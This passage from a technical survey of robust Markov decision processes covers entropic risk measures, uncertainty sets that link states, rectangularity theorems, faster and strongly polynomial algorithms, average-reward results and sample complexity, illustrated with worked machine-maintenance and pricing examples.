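Very few measures avoid both problems. Hansen and Sargent's entropy penalty corresponds to one that does, the entropic risk measure

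ρ(X) = −θ log E[ exp(−X/θ) ].

One step and two steps give the same result, as they do with Ellsberg's urn. With θ = 50, the payment is worth 52.3 whether the planner sees the tosses together or on separate days.

In 2009 Kupper and Schachermayer proved that the entropic family is the only one with this property among time-consistent measures that depend only on the distribution of the total and respond to every loss, however unlikely. Beiglböck and colleagues show that this holds even with only two periods. According to Grand-Clément, if the measure must also be coherent, only the expected value and the worst possible outcome remain. The robust MDPs of practical interest lie between these two extremes, so the timing of news affects their values.

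The entropic measure has a complication of its own when rewards are discounted. As *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) explains, it is time consistent only if the risk aversion stays constant. That applies to money measured in today's terms. Since, for a return Y due in the next period,

−θ log E[ exp(−γY/θ) ] = γ × ( −(θ/γ) log E[ exp(−Y/(θ/γ)) ] ),

a planner with θ = 50 today must use 55.6 in the next period and 61.7 in the one after, for γ = 0.9. The planner becomes less cautious as time passes, and the best action can depend on the date as well as the state.

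Beiglböck and colleagues consider it too strict to require that a measure depend only on the distribution of the total. They propose requiring equal values only for payoffs that have the same distribution and that the planner learns about in the same way over time. Under this weaker condition and mild continuity, the time-consistent measures that respond to every possible loss are exactly those that apply, at each step, some measure of the next value's distribution. Nested CVaR is one of them. This makes nested measures a coherent class in theory, but a planner who cares only about the final total still has no reason to value the two-toss payment at 0 in one case and 50 in the other.

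Benyamine and colleagues found a similar limit for uncertainty about the kernel itself. They treat the kernel as random, compute a policy's expected return for each kernel, and apply a risk measure to the resulting distribution of returns, as in percentile optimisation. They prove that if the measure depends only on this distribution and never gives a lower return a better score than a higher one, dynamic programming works for only three objectives: the worst case, the best case and the average. A planner who wants something in between can add information to the state, improve the policy directly by gradient steps, or use a nested measure.

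## Sets that link different states, and proofs that rectangularity is needed, 2012 to 2026

Adding information to the state and improving a policy by gradient steps are also the two main ways to handle an unknown that several states share. Such unknowns are common. For example, a drug that works less well than a trial suggested probably works less well at every stage of the disease, and a shop that misjudges how strongly its customers react to prices makes the same mistake every day of the week.

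Suppose the shop sells 50 units a day at a price of 10, and each 1 added to the price lowers daily sales by 2 to 6 units. It charges 12 on Fridays and 8 on Saturdays. If the true figure is 6, it sells 38 units on Friday and 62 on Saturday, for a total revenue of 952. If the figure is 2, the total is 984, so the shop is guaranteed at least 952. An s-rectangular adversary, which chooses separately in each state, uses 6 on Friday and 2 on Saturday and lowers the total to 888, a result that no single group of customers would produce.

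Li and colleagues use the Cramér-Rao bound, which limits how precise an estimator can be, to make a statistical case for sets that link states. They argue that, in large samples, the best confidence set for the kernel is an ellipsoid around the maximum likelihood estimate. In an ellipsoid, a large error in one row of the kernel leaves less room for errors in the others.

### Counting deviations from the estimate

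In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), Mannor, Mebel and Xu kept a separate set of possible parameters for each state but limited the number of states in which the parameters may differ from the estimates. They analysed two versions of this model and found one tractable even when both rewards and transition probabilities are uncertain.

Grand-Clément describes the version in which the adversary decides as the process unfolds. After each action it either leaves the estimated distribution p₀ in place or replaces it with another from U(s, a), and it can do the latter at most k times. Let j be the number of deviations it has left. The state of the problem is now the pair (s, j), and the Bellman equation for j ≥ 1 is

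V(s, j) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min{ Σ p₀(s′) V(s′, j), min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′, j − 1) } ].

For j = 0, it is the ordinary Bellman equation for the estimated kernel. The number of states grows only by a factor of k + 1. As with sa-rectangular sets, some deterministic policy is optimal, and the sets U(s, a) need not be convex.

In the machine example, take the estimated breakdown chances of 0.2 for *run* and 0.05 for *maintain*, and let each deviation raise them to at most 0.4 and 0.1:

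| Deviations left | Value of a Working machine | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.2 | Run |
| 1 | 49.7 | Run |
| 2 | 48.4 | Maintain |
| 3 | 47.4 | Maintain |
| 10 | 42.5 | Maintain |
| No limit | 38.5 | Maintain |

The limit k lets the owner move gradually from the nominal plan to the fully robust one. But with two deviations left, the best policy is to maintain until the adversary has used one of them and then to run. The owner can follow this policy only by knowing when a deviation has happened, and cannot tell from a breakdown whether its probability was 0.2 or 0.4. Without that knowledge, the owner guarantees 46.7 by always maintaining or 45.7 by always running, instead of 48.4. Grand-Clément notes that the owner could count the deviations if, for example, each one led to a state that the estimated distribution rules out.

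### k-rectangular sets

Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalised the idea in 2016 for finite-horizon problems in which the process never visits a state twice. The distributions the adversary has already used may limit its choices in the remaining states. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, these past choices can leave at most k different sets of available distributions. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because past choices never affect later ones. A limit of K deviations gives k = K + 1, with one set for each number of deviations left.

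The planner labels each state with the current set of possibilities, and the Bellman equation then holds on at most k times as many states. Unions and intersections of k-rectangular sets are also k-rectangular, though usually for a different k.

The method suits a shared unknown only if that unknown has few possible values. For a drug with three possible strengths, four labels are enough, one for each strength and one for the start, when the planner knows nothing about the strength. If the strength can be any number in an interval, each number leaves a different set of possibilities, so no finite number of labels is enough. The number of labels can also grow quickly when the planner combines rival models. With 20 candidate s-rectangular sets, past observations may rule out any combination of them, which can require about a million labels.

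A more basic difficulty is that the planner must observe the probabilities the adversary chose, whereas in a robust MDP the planner sees only the resulting states. In the drug example, the doctor would know the drug's exact strength after one treatment. Grand-Clément considers this an important limitation, and says it is unclear how to extend the model to an infinite horizon, where the process must return to some states.

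### Rows that share factors

Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, took a different approach and assumed that all rows of the kernel are mixtures of the same few distributions:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′), with the sum over i from 1 to r.

The distributions w₁, …, wᵣ are the factors. The planner knows the weights uᵢ(s, a) but not the factors. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1 for each state-action pair. Joel Goh and co-authors had already used this model in health care to compare the worst-case costs of two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer, but they did not look for the best policy.

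Without a further condition, the model can describe any uncertainty set by using a separate factor for each state-action pair. This includes sets for which evaluating a single policy is NP-hard. Goyal and Grand-Clément therefore required the adversary to choose each factor wᵢ from its own set Wᵢ, independently of the other factors. The resulting uncertainty sets are called r-rectangular. Every sa-rectangular set is r-rectangular, with one factor per state-action pair.

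The machine whose maintenance always cuts the breakdown chance to a quarter of its value under *run* is an example with two factors. Under the first factor, the machine breaks down with an unknown probability between 0 and 0.4, and under the second it always works. *Run* uses only the first factor, and *maintain* puts weight 1/4 on the first and 3/4 on the second.

If the reward depends only on the state and the action, value iteration is simple. Each sweep first finds the lowest expected next-state value for each factor,

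zᵢ = min over w in Wᵢ of Σ w(s′) V(s′),

and then sets V(s) to the maximum over a of r(s, a) + γ Σ uᵢ(s, a) zᵢ. The number of inner problems is r, instead of one for each state-action pair. With five factors, the mail-order company's model would need five per sweep instead of 128.

Goyal and Grand-Clément proved that the planner and the adversary can move in either order without changing the value, and that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. They compared their factor model with s-rectangular sets in two numerical examples, estimating the factors from the nominal kernel. The factor model's policy had better worst-case return, return under the nominal kernel and empirical performance. They concluded that the factor model is less conservative.

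### The equivalent rectangular set

Later work showed that the links between states do not explain that advantage. The sa-rectangular extension of a set is the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it. Grand-Clément proved that, when rewards do not depend on the next state, each stationary policy has the same worst-case return over a closed and bounded r-rectangular set as over its sa-rectangular extension.

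The expected next-state value for the pair (s, a) is Σ uᵢ(s, a) Σ wᵢ(s′) V(s′). The weights uᵢ(s, a) are never negative, so the sum is lowest when each factor wᵢ has its lowest expected value. The factors do not depend on s or a, so one choice of factors is worst for every row at once, and the kernel it gives belongs to the original set. None of the many kernels that the extension adds is worse. For the machine, both models again give 38.5.

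Adding states gives the same result. After action a in state s, the process moves to an extra state i with known probability uᵢ(s, a), and then to a next state drawn from wᵢ. As in the game with alternating moves, the discount factor per step is √γ. All the uncertainty lies in the rows of the r extra states, and the adversary chooses these rows independently, so the enlarged problem is sa-rectangular.

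The policy that did well in Goyal and Grand-Clément's experiments is therefore also optimal for an sa-rectangular set in which every row is a mixture of the factors. The factor model can still be a good way to find such a set, because it rules out many implausible rows. But it does not reduce the caution that comes from treating the states separately.

Other families of sets behave in the same way, including those with uncertain weights that the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair, and those in which some states have s-rectangular uncertainty while others share factors. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang consider rewards that do not depend on the next state. They prove that if the Bellman equation over the original states gives the right worst-case return for every policy, then a rectangular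 set gives the same worst-case returns. They conclude that this undermines the practical case for linked sets of this kind.

### When the reward depends on the next state

The equivalence fails when rewards depend on the next state, because the adversary must then minimise Σ w(s′) ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ), and the best factor can differ from row to row.

Grand-Clément gives an example with a single factor and two states, here called Left and Right. The process starts in Left. Whatever the current state and action, the next state is Left with an unknown probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. In each period the planner bets on whether the process will stay or move. The reward is 0 for a correct bet on staying, 1 for a correct bet on moving, and −1 for a wrong bet.

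The best stationary policy bets on staying two thirds of the time. It loses 1/3 per period on average whether the process stays or moves, so with γ = 0.9 it guarantees a discounted total of −3.33. The robust Bellman equation gives the same value, but its worst case has the process stay with probability 2/3 in both states. That requires p to be 2/3 in Left and 1/3 in Right, and a single factor cannot take both values.

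A policy that adapts can do better. It uses the same mixture for two periods and remembers the state reached after the first move. If that state was Left, it assumes from then on that Left is more likely, and bets on staying in Left and on moving in Right. If it was Right, it does the opposite. From the third period on, the average reward is −p(1 − p), which is at worst −1/4. The guarantee is

−1/3 − 0.9/3 − 0.81 × (1/4)/0.1 = −2.66.

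Here the planner gains from learning even though the set is convex, because what it learns about p in one state applies in the other. In the earlier example of a learning policy, the gain disappeared once the adversary could mix the two kernels.

Even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard with one factor. Grand-Clément, who found the proof with the help of ChatGPT, starts from the problem of finding the largest clique in a network, the largest group of people who all know each other. Each person is a state, and the process starts in one extra state. The adversary chooses a single distribution p, from which the next person is always drawn. The planner has only one action and earns 1 whenever two successive people do not know each other or are the same person.

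If the adversary spreads p evenly over a clique of n people, the planner earns 1 only when the same person comes up twice in a row, which has probability 1/n. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus implies that no p gives the planner a lower probability of earning 1 than an even spread over the largest clique. If γ = 1/2 and leaving the starting state earns nothing, the worst-case return is exactly 1/n, where n is the size of the largest clique. So a fast method for computing this return would also give the size of the largest clique quickly.

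In an ordinary MDP, the planner can replace rewards that depend on the next state with their averages. For convex s-rectangular sets, the planner can add a state for each transition and attach the reward to that state. With shared factors, adding these states breaks the factor structure, because rows that used to draw on the same distribution over next states now lead to different added states.

### Which sets allow a Bellman equation for all rewards

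These examples suggest that links between states and an exact Bellman equation may be incompatible in general. Researchers proved this between 2024 and 2026 in several forms:

| What must hold for all rewards and discount factors | Sets considered | Sets for which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The s-rectangular Bellman equation gives the worst-case return of every stationary policy | Closed, bounded and convex | Only s-rectangular sets |
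| Some policy is optimal from every starting distribution | Closed, bounded and convex | Only s-rectangular sets |
| Some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting distribution | Closed and bounded | Only sets whose convex hull is sa-rectangular |

The first result, by Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, also has an sa-rectangular version. The work on optimal policies is in a separate 2026 paper by Benyamine, Grand-Clément and three co-authors. The results in the last two rows require at least two states and two actions. All three results let the rewards depend on the next state. A policy is uniformly optimal if it is optimal from every starting distribution.

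The proof of the first result sets the discount factor to zero, so only the immediate reward counts. Suppose a machine can be new or worn, and its unknown chance of breaking down, q, is the same in both conditions and lies between 0.1 and 0.4. A new machine earns 1 if it keeps working. A worn one earns 1 if it breaks down, perhaps because it is insured. The Bellman equation uses the worst q for each condition separately, which is 0.4 for the new machine and 0.1 for the worn one, so the values are 0.6 and 0.1. If a fair coin decides the machine's condition, the equation gives an expected reward of 0.35. The true expected reward is (1 − q)/2 + q/2, which is 0.5 for every q.

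To avoid such errors for all rewards, the set must contain a single kernel that is worst in every state, even when the planner's reward in each state can be any linear function of the probabilities there. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang call this the simultaneous solvability property. A convex set with this property must be a product over states. Otherwise, the product of its projections onto the individual states would contain some kernel K outside the set. A hyperplane would then separate K from the set, so some linear function of the kernel would be lower at K than anywhere in the set. This function is a sum of one term per state, and by the property a single member of the set minimises every term. The function's value at that member would be at most its value at K, which is a contradiction.

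The argument about uniformly optimal policies also starts from a set that is not a product. For some rewards, the kernel that is worst on average over all starting states then differs, in some state s, from the kernel that is worst when the process starts in s. A uniformly optimal policy would have to be a best reply to both. The proof adjusts the rewards so that this policy uses every action with positive probability, which a best reply can do only if all actions earn the same. The rewards can also be chosen so that the two kernels affect the actions in different proportions, and then the actions cannot all earn the same under both. So no uniformly optimal policy exists for these rewards, even among policies that use the whole history.

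Convexity matters because linear functions reach their minimum at the corners of a set. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang describe a process with two states and one action, so that a kernel consists of two numbers. Their set contains the kernels (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). It is not a product, because (0, 1/2) is missing. But (1/2, 1/2) is never the only worst kernel for a linear function, so the Bellman equation for evaluating policies is still exact.

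The theorems show that a planner who wants an exact Bellman equation on the original states, whatever the rewards, has to use a rectangular set. The cold-winter example is consistent with this, because its recursion is exact for a reason specific to its rewards: breakdowns are always bad. The theorems also allow a Bellman equation on an enlarged state, like the one that counts deviations.

### Searching for the worst kernel directly

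A planner who wants to keep a linked set can improve the policy by gradient steps instead of using the Bellman equation. Each step needs the worst kernel for the current policy, and finding it is NP-hard. Li and colleagues offer two methods for this. The first, projected Langevin dynamics, is a randomised search that moves the kernel toward worse outcomes, adds noise to escape local optima and returns the kernel to the set whenever it leaves. It finds the true worst kernel, but slowly. The second is a deterministic gradient method, which is efficient but may stop at a kernel that is not the worst. Li and colleagues prove that its error is proportional to a measure of how far the set is from being rectangular.

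An actor-critic algorithm, which alternates between updating the policy and re-evaluating it, then comes within ε of the best policy in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴. Li and colleagues call this the first complete solution scheme for linked sets with guarantees of global optimality. The problem is still computationally hard, because finding the worst kernel is hard.

In the clique example, a downhill search can stop before it reaches the worst case. Suppose the network consists of a pair of friends and a separate group of three friends. If the search starts with p spread evenly over the pair, the planner's return is 1/2. Moving a little probability to the group of three makes it more likely that two successive people are strangers, so the return rises and the search stops. The worst case is 1/3, with p spread evenly over the three.

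An error of this kind makes the planner too optimistic, because any kernel in the set other than the worst one gives a return above the true guarantee. Replacing the set with its rectangular extension makes the planner too pessimistic. In the same network, the extension lets the adversary choose a different next person in each state and always move between friends, so the return is 0. Together, the two calculations show that the guarantee lies between 0 and 1/2. If the bounds are close, the planner knows, without solving the hard problem, that the links between states hardly matter for that policy.

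Other algorithms rely on a particular shape of set. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang mention sets defined by a norm, such as a ball around the whole estimated kernel, in which all the rows share one allowance for deviating from the estimate. Each way of dividing the allowance among the rows gives an sa-rectangular set, and a policy's worst return over the ball is the lowest of its worst returns over these sets. Evaluating a policy for one division is easy, so the hard part is finding the worst division, which involves one number per row instead of a whole distribution.

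A method that adjusts only the action probabilities in each state can do no better than the best stationary policy. In the one-factor betting example, that policy guarantees −3.33, and the planner can reach −2.66 only by remembering the past.

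## Faster algorithms and learning from samples, 2007 to 2026

Robust value iteration solves any problem with rectangular sets to any accuracy, but it becomes slow when the discount factor is close to 1. Reducing the initial error a hundredfold takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999, and every sweep solves an inner problem for each state-action pair. After 2005, researchers worked on faster sweeps and on exact methods. They also asked how many observations a planner needs when the kernel at the center of the uncertainty set is unknown.

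### Why the linear program fails

Linear programming solves an ordinary MDP without sweeps. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2022), in *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes*, note that it is the only known way to solve these MDPs in polynomial time when the discount factor may be arbitrarily close to 1. The method does not carry over directly to the robust problem, because the permitted values no longer form a convex set, as discussed in the section on the robust Bellman equation.

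For example, suppose the machine's breakdown chance under *run* is between 0 and 0.4. The constraint for *run* is

W ≥ 10 + 0.9 · min over q from 0 to 0.4 of [ (1 − q)W + qB ].

The pair W = 100, B = 300 satisfies the constraint, because the adversary chooses q = 0 and the right-hand side is 100. The pair W = 0, B = −30 also satisfies it, because the adversary chooses q = 0.4 and the right-hand side is −0.8. But halfway between them, at W = 50 and B = 135, the right-hand side is 55, which exceeds W, so the constraint fails.

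If the planner knew that a Broken machine is worth less than a Working one, q would always be 0.4 and the linear program would work. With 64 states, however, the values could be ranked in about 10⁸⁹ ways.

### Evaluating policies less exactly

Robust policy iteration needs only a few rounds, but each round must find the worst-case value of a policy. In 2013 Kaufman and Schaefer adapted modified policy iteration, which replaces this evaluation with a limited number of sweeps, to sa-rectangular sets. A sweep with a fixed policy solves one inner problem per state, so with 500 states and 10 actions it solves 500 inner problems, compared with 5,000 for a full sweep over all actions. Once the method has found the optimal policy, a fixed-policy sweep shrinks the error by the same factor γ as a full sweep.

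Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann extended the idea to s-rectangular sets with partial policy iteration, which evaluates each policy to within a tolerance and tightens the tolerance each round, so little computation goes to the poor early policies.

They combined it with a fast method for weighted L1 balls, in which errors in some next states count for more than errors in others. The method starts from a radius of zero and tracks how the worst distribution changes as the radius grows. In the three-state example with equal weights, the adversary first moves probability from A to C. Each 0.01 it moves lowers the expected value by 0.8, until A is empty and the value has fallen from 72 to 32. It then takes probability from B, which lowers the value by only 0.4 for each 0.01. Plotted against the radius, the worst-case value is therefore a series of straight segments, and once the planner has computed them,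 it can easily find the worst-case value for any radius.

### Faster sweeps for s-rectangular sets

Knowing the answer for any radius is useful when the actions of a state share one allowance. By the minimax theorem, the planner can let the adversary choose its table first and then take the best single action. The adversary therefore lowers the highest score as far as its allowance permits. For a target level u, the planner computes the smallest deviation that brings each action's score down to u and adds them up. If the total is within the allowance, the planner tries a lower level, and otherwise a higher one. Repeatedly halving the range of possible levels finds the exact one.

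In the machine example with a shared total of 0.2, a Working machine is worth 32.85 at the solution and a Broken one 9.56. Under the estimates, *run* scores 35.37 and *maintain* 34.52, and each 0.01 added to an action's breakdown chance lowers its score by 0.21. Lowering both scores to 34 uses 0.065 + 0.025 = 0.090 of the total, and lowering them to 32 would take 0.281. The search ends at 32.85, where the adversary uses the full 0.2 by adding 0.120 to the breakdown chance for *run* and 0.080 to that for *maintain*.

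In 2026, Ho and colleagues applied this reduction to every s-rectangular set that limits the sum of the actions' deviations from their estimates, provided the deviation measure is convex and zero only at the estimate. They give exact methods for weighted L1 and weighted Euclidean distances and approximate ones for relative entropy and a related divergence. These sets do not include ellipsoids that link the errors of different actions, or the factor models of the previous section. The new methods solve robust MDPs several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary MDP methods.

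A 2021 method by Derman and co-authors comes even closer to the speed of an ordinary MDP by replacing the adversary with a penalty in the Bellman equation. But according to Ho and colleagues, the penalty corresponds to an adversary that may choose "probabilities" that are negative or do not add up to 1, which can make the policies too cautious. The method also requires uncertainty sets whose size shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of states.

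### Policy gradients and contaminated kernels

Policy-gradient methods for rectangular sets followed from 2022, when Wang and Zou developed one for sa-rectangular contamination sets. In these sets, the next state follows the estimate with probability 1 − R and a distribution of the adversary's choice with probability R. The worst expected value has a simple form:

(1 − R) Σ p₀(s′) V(s′) + R · min over s′ of V(s′).

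The last term is the same for every state and action, so, like a constant added to all rewards, it does not affect which policy is best. The robust problem therefore has the same optimal policy as an ordinary one with discount factor γ(1 − R).

For the machine with R = 0.25, this discount factor is 0.675, and the owner should run the machine rather than maintain it. The adversary raises the breakdown chance from 0.2 to 0.4 under *run* and from 0.05 to about 0.29 under *maintain*, so maintenance no longer prevents enough breakdowns to be worth its cost. A contamination set is easy to compute with, but it adds caution by making the planner short-sighted, which suits a maintenance problem poorly.

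Later methods cover more uncertainty sets but need more computation. The method of Li and co-authors works for general sa-rectangular sets if a separate routine supplies the worst-case score of each action. For s-rectangular sets, one method solves a relaxed problem with norm balls, and others use more computation to solve the exact problem for general sets.

### A convex formulation with enormous numbers

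Grand-Clément and Petrik found the first convex formulation of the robust problem, for both sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. They begin by replacing the maximum over actions with a smooth approximation,

(1/b) log[ average over actions of exp(b × score) ].

With A actions, this is at most (log A)/b below the true maximum, and the resulting values are at most (log A)/(b(1 − γ)) too low. The next step is to use x(s) = exp(bV(s)) as the unknowns instead of V(s). For sa-rectangular sets, the condition that V is at most its smoothed Bellman update becomes

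x(s) ≤ average over a of { exp(b r(s, a)) · min over p in U(s, a) of Π x(s′)^(γp(s′)) },

where Π is a product over next states. For each p, this product is a concave function of x, because the exponents are non-negative and add up to less than 1. Minima, sums and positive multiples of such functions preserve concavity, so the permitted x form a convex set, and a planner can search it for the largest values.

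The drawback is the size of the coefficient exp(b r(s, a)). For the machine, an accuracy of 0.1 requires b to be about 69, so the coefficient for *run* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. The formulation shows that the robust problem has a hidden convex structure, but it is not yet a practical method.

### Exact answers in strongly polynomial time

Robust value iteration only approximates the exact values, and each further digit of accuracy takes more sweeps. A strongly polynomial algorithm computes them exactly, in a number of arithmetic steps that depends only on the size of the problem, not on how many digits its probabilities have. In 2011 Ye found one for ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor, and in 2013 Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick extended the result to games with alternating moves.

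It does not carry over directly to robust MDPs. The known conversion gives the adversary one move for each corner of its uncertainty set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, point out that the polynomial bound claimed in a 2021 paper did not account for this growth. They proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for sa-rectangular L∞ balls, in which each probability may differ from its estimate by up to a fixed amount. Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on a Google DeepMind model, later found a stronger version of one of their lemmas. In a second paper that year, Asadi and colleagues proved the same result for L1 balls.

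The bound on the number of policies comes from an argument by Ye, which *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) adapts. In the adapted argument, an action's gap in state s is the amount by which its score falls short of V(s) when V gives the value of the next state. A policy that uses an action with gap g is at least g below the optimum in that state. If g is the largest gap among the policy's actions, the policy is at most g/(1 − γ) below the optimum in any state.

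Each round of policy iteration multiplies the largest shortfall by γ or less. Let T be the smallest number of rounds for which γᵀ is below (1 − γ)/2. After T rounds, the shortfall is less than g/2, so no later policy can use the action with gap g. Every T rounds therefore eliminate at least one action. With S states and A state-action pairs, at most A − S actions have a positive gap, so the method finds an optimal policy after at most (A − S)T rounds. For the machine, T is 29 and the bound is 29 rounds, although the method needed only one switch.

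In each round, the adversary must also evaluate a policy exactly, which it does by its own policy iteration. For L1 balls and intervals, the worst distribution depends only on the order of the next states by value. Zhong and Ye use this to show that the adversary's error after each round is at most γ/(1 − γ) times a difference between the true worst-case values of two states. That difference must at least halve every T rounds. Grouped by powers of two, the differences between S numbers fall into at most 2S − 3 size classes. Each halving moves the difference to a smaller class, so the error becomes zero once no smaller class remains. At a fixed discount factor, the total number of arithmetic steps grows at most like (A − S + 1)(S⁴ + AS). For weighted L1 balls and Wasserstein balls, Zhong and Ye prove a similar bound with S⁷ instead of S⁴ and an extra logarithmic factor.

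Suilen and Pérez study sa-rectangular uncertainty sets defined by any list of linear inequalities. They evaluate a policy by solving a single linear program, using duality to replace the constraints for infinitely many distributions with finitely many constraints. Robust policy iteration then takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed, though the running time can depend on the number of digits in the data.

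For the same class of sets, and also for uncertain rewards, Zhong and Ye built the exact linear program that had been missing. It contains a copy of the value vector for each of the AT + 1 steps of a complete run of robust policy iteration. For the mail-order company, that is 29,185 copies instead of the 2⁶⁴ needed to cover every policy separately. The objective weights earlier steps much more heavily than later ones, so that the solver settles them in order. For the company, the largest weight would have more than 350,000 digits, so the construction is mainly of theoretical interest.

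| Work | Uncertainty sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Schaefer, 2013 | sa-rectangular | Fewer inner problems per sweep |
| Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020 | sa- and s-rectangular weighted L1 balls | Fast sweeps and partial policy iteration |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2022 | sa- and s-rectangular | Convex formulation, approximate |
| Ho and colleagues, 2026 | s-rectangular, with a limit on the sum of the actions' deviations | Fast sweeps |
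| Asadi and colleagues, 2026 | sa-rectangular L∞ balls | Strongly polynomial |
| Asadi and colleagues, 2026 | sa-rectangular L1 and L∞ balls | Strongly polynomial |
| Suilen and Pérez, 2026 | sa-rectangular polytopes | Polynomial |
| Zhong and Ye, 2026 | sa-rectangular polytopes | Exact linear program |
| Zhong and Ye, 2026 | sa-rectangular L1, weighted L1, interval and Wasserstein | Strongly polynomial |

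The polynomial results in the table all assume a fixed discount factor γ. Suilen and Pérez show that if γ is part of the input, a polynomial algorithm for sa-rectangular polytopes would also solve parity games, a type of two-player game on a graph, in polynomial time, and whether that is possible is a long-standing open question. For s-rectangular polytopes, the optimal values can be irrational, so in general no linear program with rational coefficients can represent them.

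### The long-run average reward

All the algorithms above rely on the contraction, which is lost when the planner maximises the long-run average reward. The average can also jump when a probability changes slightly. Suppose a machine earns 1 per period until it fails for good. Its average reward is 1 if it never fails, but 0 if it fails with probability 0.001 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same change lowers the value only from 10 to 9.91.

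In 2007 Tewari and Bartlett extended interval MDPs to average rewards by studying the discounted problem as γ approaches 1. They proved that some policy, called Blackwell optimal, is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, and gave algorithms that converge to the optimal values. In 2023 Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille showed that such a policy may not exist for other sa-rectangular sets, although a stationary deterministic policy is always optimal for the average reward. They also gave a condition that guarantees a Blackwell optimal policy and holds for practically all the sets in use.

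For s-rectangular sets, they found that a policy that depends on the date can do better than any stationary one. A version of the Big Match, a game from the 1950s, shows why. In each period an event happens with a fixed but unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1. If the planner continues, it earns 1 when the event does not happen. If it stops, its reward is fixed from then on, at 1 per period if the event happens in the period when it stops and at 0 if not.

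A stationary policy that stops with positive probability eventually stops, so its average is p, and the adversary sets p to 0. A policy that never stops averages 1 − p, and the adversary sets p to 1. Every stationary policy therefore guarantees 0. But a planner who stops with probability 1/2 in the first period and never afterward averages p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 for every p.

With discounting, the best stationary policy stops with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) in each period, which is 1/11 for γ = 0.9 and 1/101 for γ = 0.99. It guarantees half of the highest possible return. In this example, solving discounted problems with γ ever closer to 1 gives the right value, but the stopping probability approaches 0, and the limiting policy never stops and guarantees nothing.

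### How many samples robust planning needs

The algorithms described so far assume that the center of the uncertainty set is known. In robust reinforcement learning, the planner must learn it from samples. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of observed transitions needed to guarantee a policy within ε of the best one with a chosen probability. In the simplest setting, called a generative model, the planner can draw any number of next states for any state and action, for example from a simulator. It draws N samples for each state-action pair, estimates the transition kernel, puts a ball of radius δ around each row of the estimate and runs robust value iteration.

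Here the radius describes how much the system in which the policy will run may differ from the one that produced the samples. It stays fixed as the data accumulate, whereas the radius of a confidence region shrinks. The goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case performance over a ball of that radius around the true kernel of the system that produced the samples.

Ordinary planning needs about SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for rewards between 0 and 1, as described in the first section, where A is now the number of actions per state. Early bounds for robust planning were much higher. In 2022 Panaganti and Kalathil proved a bound for total variation balls that grows like S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). Their bound for relative-entropy balls also contained a factor of exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 22,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. In the same year, Yang, Zhang and Zhang replaced the exponential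 factor with 1/p², where p is the smallest positive transition probability in the kernel.

Later proofs reduced S² to S because the planner needs accurate expected values for only one vector of next-state values, the robust values themselves, and the error for a single vector does not grow with S. Petrik and Russell objected to confidence regions for a similar reason.

In 2023 Shi and colleagues, in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, showed that robustness can either raise or lower the number of samples. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, list the current bounds for these sets and improve those for relative entropy. The table gives the sample size as a multiple of the one for ordinary planning, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.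 The last column takes γ = 0.99, δ = 0.25 and a smallest positive probability p of 0.01:

| Set | Multiple of the ordinary sample size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | min{ 1, (1 − γ)/δ } | 0.04 |
| Chi-square | Between 1 + δ/(1 − γ) and 1 + max{δ, √δ}/(1 − γ) | 26 to 51 |
| Relative entropy, δ between 1 − γ and 1 | Between max{ 1, δe^δ/(1 − γ), δ²(1 − γ)/p } and 1 + min{ e^(δ/p), √δ/p } + √δ/(1 − γ) | 32 to 101 |

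The same radius allows a different amount of change in each kind of ball, so the example does not show how the sets rank for a planner who has a particular change in mind.

### Why total variation helps and chi-square hurts

In a total variation ball, the adversary can move a probability of δ to the worst state after every action. Let M and m be the highest and lowest robust values of any state. The worst expected next-state value is at most (1 − δ)M + δm, so with rewards between 0 and 1,

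M ≤ 1 + γ[ (1 − δ)M + δm ] and m ≥ γm.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

M − m ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.2, the values of the best and worst states differ by at most 4.8, whereas in an ordinary MDP they can differ by close to 100. Errors in the estimated probabilities matter only to the extent that next-state values differ, so the planner needs fewer samples. For 64 states, two actions and ε = 1, the formula gives 6.4 million samples instead of 128 million.

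The planner needs less data because this very pessimistic model makes the problem easier, not because robust methods use data more efficiently. In the model, the process may jump to the worst state at any time, so the distant future hardly matters.

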